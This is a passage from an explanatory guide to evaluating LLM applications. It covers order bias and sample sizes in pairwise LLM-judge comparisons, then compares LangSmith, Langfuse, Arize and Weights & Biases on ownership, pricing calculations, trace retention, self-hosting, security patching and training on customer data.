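Order bias matters most in pairwise evaluation, where the judge sees two answers to the same input and picks the better one. LangChain's *Pairwise Evaluations with LangSmith* (2024) introduced the feature with a demonstration in which four LLMs summarised each of 10 academic papers as an engaging tweet. A judge graded every tweet alone, from 1 to 5, on criteria such as an engaging title and the use of emojis. Three of the four LLMs got perfect scores, so the grades did not distinguish between them. When the judge then compared tweets directly, it showed clear preferences for some models over others.

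This shows that the pairwise judge distinguished between the models, but not that its choices were right, because LangChain didn't report checking whether people preferred the same tweets. A judge that always chose the longer tweet could have produced equally clear preferences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some reason for caution about model judges. Two older OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer separately. The separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, yet the judges often picked a winner anyway. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the one the same judge gave most often for that pair. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, which made the test hard, and varied their order, so some of the inconsistent verdicts may reflect order bias.

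LangSmith can randomise the order of the two answers, but the option is off by default. The developer has to turn it on:

```python
evaluate(
    ("refund-old", "refund-new"),
    evaluators=[ranked_preference],
    randomize_order=True,
)
```

LangChain's *How to run a pairwise evaluation* treats randomising the order as optional and recommends dealing with order bias mainly through the judge's prompt. Randomisation is off by default, which seems wrong. If the old version always comes first and the judge has Qwen's bias, one version would win about 14 of 20 comparisons even if the two were equally good. Randomising spreads the bias over both versions, but each verdict is still as unreliable as before. A more careful evaluator calls the judge twice, once in each order, and records a tie when the verdicts conflict.

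Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that order bias often does less harm than it appears to. They had six small models rank school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Most of the inconsistency came from pairs close in quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the most unequal pairs but only 66% of the closest ones. Mistakes on close pairs hardly affect a ranking of 200 texts. They matter more to a developer comparing two versions of one prompt, because the two versions will often produce nearly the same answers.

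Ties can make the results easy to misread. In LangChain's sample code, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and in a tie both get 0. If the new prompt wins 8 comparisons, loses 4 and ties 8, its average is 0.40 and the old one's is 0.20. Someone who reads 0.40 as a win rate and forgets the ties would think the new prompt had lost. A tie also gets the same scores whether both answers were excellent or both promised a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

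To check the judge, the developer can send the same two experiments to a pairwise annotation queue, where people choose A, B or "Equal" for each criterion. The tweet demonstration does not include this step.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose the new refund prompt beats the old one on 13 of 20 examples and loses on 7, with no ties. If the two were equally good, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 26% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.26). This is weak evidence of a difference. A result of 15 to 5 has a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 10 examples, 8 to 2 gives 0.11, so the new prompt would need to win at least 9 to get below the threshold.

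LangChain's suggested 10 to 20 examples are therefore enough to detect a large difference, but often too few to detect a moderate one. A prompt with a true win rate of 65% would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons only about a quarter of the time. With 60 examples, a 65% win rate means 39 wins to 21, and the p-value falls to about 0.03. The 60 examples have to be different questions, because running the same 20 three times mostly measures how consistent the LLM is on those 20.

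LangChain offers the number as a starting point, and it is a sensible one for finding plain mistakes. If the new prompt produces an answer promising a refund on a 65-day-old order, that one example is enough to stop the release. The developer needs the larger set when no such mistake turns up and the only evidence for the new prompt is that it won more of the comparisons.

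## Choosing between LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize and Weights & Biases

The shop could also have used Langfuse, Arize or Weights & Biases to find the "#" fault, correct the prompt and test the change. All three record traces and score outputs, as LangSmith does, and comparing two prompts takes just as many examples in any of them. The products differ more in price, who holds the customer's data, and what else the vendor sells.

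### Where the four products come from

LangChain gives away its frameworks and sells LangSmith, hosting and a gateway. It argues that one vendor can support an agent throughout its lifecycle. A developer who uses LangGraph can turn on tracing with a single setting, replay the agent's saved states in a tool called Studio, and host the finished agent from the same account.

Langfuse's three founders started out building agents themselves. Clemens, Marc and Max (2026) recall in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* that in early 2023, at the start-up programme Y Combinator, they and the other founders kept running into the same debugging problems, so they built a rough tracing tool that was easy to run on one's own servers. They released Langfuse under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and run the code without paying. Langfuse doesn't sell an agent framework or host agents. It argues that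 customers who change framework can keep the same traces, datasets and prompts.

Arize started before the LLM boom, with a product that monitored machine-learning models such as fraud detectors and warned when live data no longer resembled their training data. It now has two products for LLM applications, Phoenix and Arize AX. Phoenix is free to download and run, but its licence bars others from selling it as a hosted service. Arize AX is the commercial platform, which developers use to evaluate LLM applications and agents before and after release, according to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*.

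Weights & Biases started in 2017 as a company serving people who train models. Its original product stores the settings and results of each training run, so a researcher can see which of 200 attempts worked best and why. The company later added Weave, which traces and evaluates LLM applications. Like LangSmith, Weave has a decorator for tracing functions.

### What the acquisitions do to independence

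Larger companies have bought two of LangSmith's three rivals and agreed to buy the third. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025. ClickHouse (2026) announced on 16 January that it had acquired Langfuse. On 13 August, Dynatrace (2026) signed an agreement to buy Arize for $915 million in cash and stock. Arize then had about 200 employees, according to TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development*.

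Langfuse, which still presents itself as the independent choice, is independent of agent frameworks, but its owner, ClickHouse, sells the database in which Langfuse stores every trace. Langfuse's cloud service was already a large ClickHouse customer before the acquisition. The link now also affects companies that want to run the paid edition on their own servers. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists that edition as bundled with a paid ClickHouse plan, with an additional charge for Langfuse.

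ClickHouse said that Langfuse's core features would stay under the MIT licence. The founders wrote, slightly more cautiously, that there were "no planned changes to licensing". The licence itself protects customers better than either statement, because ClickHouse can't withdraw it from code it has already published. If a later version became closed, customers could keep running the last open one, though someone would have to maintain it.

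Dynatrace sells general monitoring software, so it has an interest in getting Arize's customers to monitor their servers with Dynatrace too. CoreWeave presumably wants Weights & Biases users to rent its machines. LangChain remains a separate company, although Alphabet's CapitalG fund led its November 2026 investment round. It also has more to sell alongside its tracing product than Langfuse does. None of the four is neutral, so it makes more sense to compare how hard each product would be to leave.

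### Does LangSmith suit only LangChain users?

LangSmith's integrations and OpenTelemetry support also cover applications built without LangChain, although it is often described as requiring LangChain. LangChain calls the product "framework agnostic" in its AWS Marketplace listing, *LangSmith Agent Engineering Platform (Self-Hosted)*. Langfuse, a competitor, also says that LangSmith does not require LangChain.

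According to LangChain's year-end statistics, about 16% of LangSmith traces in 2024 came from frameworks other than LangChain's own. Some customers therefore used it without LangChain. The figure is two years old and is based on traces rather than customers, so one very busy application could have shifted it.

The charge is more accurate for the newer services. Studio inspects LangGraph's saved states, and Fleet and Managed Deep Agents are part of LangChain's own suite. If the refund assistant only sends traces to LangSmith, the shop can redirect them by changing an address (with OpenTelemetry) or replacing decorators. But if LangChain also hosts the assistant and stores its paused approvals, the shop has to move a running service to switch platforms.

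Langfuse says most teams see their first traces on the day they switch from LangSmith, but the rest of the migration is harder. Developers can copy datasets and prompts across with the SDKs. They have to recreate the judges, though, and should check them against human labels again. The old traces stay in LangSmith until they expire.

### A bill for 500,000 traces

Langfuse's comparison of the two products includes a worked example with 500,000 traces a month. Each trace has ten steps and one score, five people use the tool, and the company wants to keep its traces for 12 months. Langfuse calculates a monthly bill of $621 for its own Pro plan and $3,895 for LangSmith's Plus plan. As a rival chose the example, it is worth redoing the sum:

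| Part of the LangSmith bill | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 5 × $39 | $195 |
| Traces beyond the first 10,000 | 490,000 × $0.005 | $2,450 |
| Longer retention | 500,000 × $0.0025 | $1,250 |
| Total | | $3,895 |

LangChain's *Pricing* confirms the $39 seat, the 10,000 included traces and the extra fee for longer retention. The price per trace is less certain. *LangSmith pricing at a glance* (2026), a June guide from the vendor inference.net, gives the official price as $2.50 per 1,000 traces, half the figure Langfuse gives. LangChain may have raised the price since then, or one of the two sources may be wrong. At the lower rate the total is $2,670, still more than four times the total for Langfuse.

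Langfuse bills each trace, step and score as one unit. A trace with ten steps and one score therefore uses 12 units, and 500,000 such traces use 6 million. Of the $621 total, $199 is the Pro plan's base price. The other $422 would be exactly the charge for those units if the first 100,000 were free, the next 900,000 cost $8 per 100,000, and the rest cost $7 per 100,000. Those rates are consistent with the advertised rate of $8 with volume discounts.

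The example isn't quite fair to either product on retention, because LangSmith's cloud no longer offers 12 months, and the $1,250 is for 180 days. Few teams need to keep every trace that long. If the company in the example kept all its traces for the standard 14 days, LangSmith would cost $2,645, and keeping a tenth of them for 180 days would add $125. Langfuse's bill would also fall, to about $451 at the same usage rates, on its $29 Core plan, which keeps traces for 90 days.

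The number of steps matters more, since LangSmith charges the same for a trace with five steps as for one with 150:

| Steps per trace | Langfuse Pro | LangSmith, 14 days | LangSmith, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $446 | $2,645 | $3,895 |
| 10 | $621 | $2,645 | $3,895 |
| 50 | $2,021 | $2,645 | $3,895 |
| 100 | $3,771 | $2,645 | $3,895 |
| 150 | $5,521 | $2,645 | $3,895 |

These figures apply Langfuse's $7 rate at every volume, so further discounts would lower the figures in the bottom rows. At that rate, LangSmith becomes cheaper at about 68 steps per trace with 14-day retention and about 104 with 180-day retention. LangSmith's lower price from June would reduce those thresholds to about 33 and 69 steps. The kettle trace had five steps below the top run, so the refund assistant would be far cheaper to trace in Langfuse. A coding agent that makes 150 calls to finish a task could be cheaper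 to trace in LangSmith.

The result may differ again for small users. A lone developer who records 5,000 such ten-step traces a month pays nothing for LangSmith. In Langfuse, those traces come to 60,000 units, which exceeds the free plan's 50,000, so the developer would need the $29 plan. With five users and 10,000 traces, LangSmith costs $195 for the seats alone, while Langfuse costs about $31. LangChain also charges for invited users who never log in, so it is expensive to give accountants and customer-service staff occasional access.

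### Charges outside the example

Langfuse's calculation covers only seats and traces. Engine, the agent that looks for faults in other agents' traces, can cost more than the tracing. LangChain estimates that each Engine run costs $7 to $45 and schedules one every six hours, which comes to $840 to $5,400 for the 120 runs in a 30-day month. Perceived Error, a judge that LangChain trained, costs 1.5 cents per evaluation, so scoring 100,000 conversations a month would add $1,500.

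LangChain's definition of a trace also includes evaluator runs. A team that wants an LLM judge to score every conversation should check first whether each score will be billed as another trace.

Online evaluators can also raise the bill by extending retention. When a new online evaluator scores a trace, LangChain moves that trace from 14-day to 180-day retention, at the higher price, unless the developer turns this off for that evaluator. Automation rules (instructions such as "add every failed run to a review queue") do the same by default. A rule that matches one run extends retention for the whole trace, and a rule for threads extends it for every trace in the conversation.

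LangChain reasons that traces worth scoring are worth keeping, and that customers should pay much less for the ones nobody looks at. This is reasonable when a judge scores a small sample, but a judge that scores every trace moves them all to the more expensive tier without anyone choosing longer storage.

Customers can set a monthly limit on extended traces, but once they reach it, LangSmith stops any evaluator or rule that would extend another trace. The judge that checks for false refund promises could therefore stop running on the 20th of the month. It's safer to turn off the extension for that judge and use a separate rule to keep, say, 10% of all traces and every trace with an error.

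### Who holds the traces

A refund trace may contain a customer's name, address and complaint, so some companies won't send it to a vendor. They can run Langfuse's free edition on their own servers, though they still pay for the machines and for someone to maintain the database. The free edition includes all the core features and company-wide login. Audit logs, access control by project and automatic retention policies require the paid edition.

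LangChain allows self-hosting only on its Enterprise plan, which has no published price. That plan also has a hybrid option, in which customers run agents on their own machines but, under LangChain's *Terms of Service* (2025), the traces go to LangChain's cloud. The price list also gives LangChain's cloud as the data location for this option. A shop that needs to keep its customers' addresses in-house therefore needs full self-hosting.

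In May 2026 LangChain moved the traces in its US cloud to SmithDB, a database it had built. LangSmith had previously used ClickHouse, whose maker had bought Langfuse four months earlier. The timing may be a coincidence, since a new database usually takes longer than four months to build. Self-hosted LangSmith still runs on two open-source databases, ClickHouse and Postgres. LangChain offers SmithDB for self-hosting only as a beta with a waiting list.

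LangChain reports that SmithDB makes the main parts of LangSmith up to 15 times faster. Customers are unlikely to confirm this publicly, because the November 2025 terms forbid them from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the platform.

Langfuse objects that LangSmith's database, SmithDB, is closed, while anyone can run and query ClickHouse. Cloud customers can't access LangSmith's database directly anyway, so the export rules matter more than the storage engine. Langfuse reports that accounts created after 3 August 2026 need the Enterprise plan for bulk export. Smaller customers can still fetch runs through LangSmith's API, but rate limits make this slow for a large history, most of which is gone after 14 days. A company that wants its own archive would do better to send a second copy of each trace to its own storage from the start, which OpenTelemetry makes fairly simple.

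The 180-day limit took effect on 14 September 2026 and also applies to Enterprise cloud customers. In June, the longer tier still lasted 400 days. Datasets don't expire, so if a developer adds the cracked-kettle conversation to a test set, the customer's details will stay there after LangSmith deletes the trace, until someone removes them. The developer should therefore remove names and addresses before adding the example.

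Security is another reason to consider what a trace contains. LangSmith Studio had a flaw that could let an attacker steal a user's access token and take over the account. LangChain patched it in December 2025, according to Blockchain News, before it became public in 2026 as CVE-2026-25750. Cloud customers get such patches automatically, but companies that host LangSmith themselves must install them.

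### Training on customers' traces

Langfuse reports that since 1 December 2026 LangChain has been allowed to train models on traces from customers on its self-serve plans (Developer and Plus) unless they opt out in their settings. These traces include inputs, outputs and the steps in between. Opting out later stops only future use. Enterprise contracts exclude training.

LangChain's own price list contradicts this, stating that the company will not train on customers' data. In its November 2025 terms, LangChain also promised not to use customer data to train or improve its products. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a later version in which the ban explicitly mentioned large language models.

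Langfuse's account of the change seems credible, although a rival has an obvious motive to publicise it. Langfuse gives a date, the plans affected and the place to opt out, and cites LangChain's own FAQ. LangChain may not have updated its price list. Opting out late doesn't undo earlier use, so self-serve customers should look for the setting before sending any more traces. Langfuse states in its *Privacy FAQ* that it does not train models on client data.

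### Which needs favour which product

LangSmith makes most sense for a team that already builds with LangGraph and wants LangChain to host its application. For example, if a shop's refund assistant has to wait all weekend for someone to approve a $200 refund, the shop can use one supplier to pause the assistant, host it and trace what it did. LangSmith also suits a single developer who can stay within the free allowance, and it may suit a team whose agents take a hundred or more steps per task.

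Langfuse is the better choice for a company that must keep traces on its own servers but doesn't want to negotiate an Enterprise contract. It's also much cheaper for short traces, especially when many people need access. Companies that use several programming languages or frameworks may prefer it too. Canva, for example, sends traces from Java through OpenTelemetry and from Python through Langfuse's SDK.

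Arize suits a company that already monitors fraud or recommendation models and wants to monitor its LLM applications in the same place. Dynatrace customers have a further reason to consider it, although they should ask which of the two companies' products will be kept after the merger. Phoenix is a cheap way to try Arize's approach without buying AX. Weights & Biases is strongest for teams that train or fine-tune their own models, because they can see training runs and tests of the finished application side by side. A team that only calls another company's LLM would have little use for tracking training runs.

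A team that can't decide between LangSmith and Langfuse can send the same traces to both for two weeks. It should remove personal data before sending them, then count the steps per trace and use its own numbers to calculate what each product would cost.
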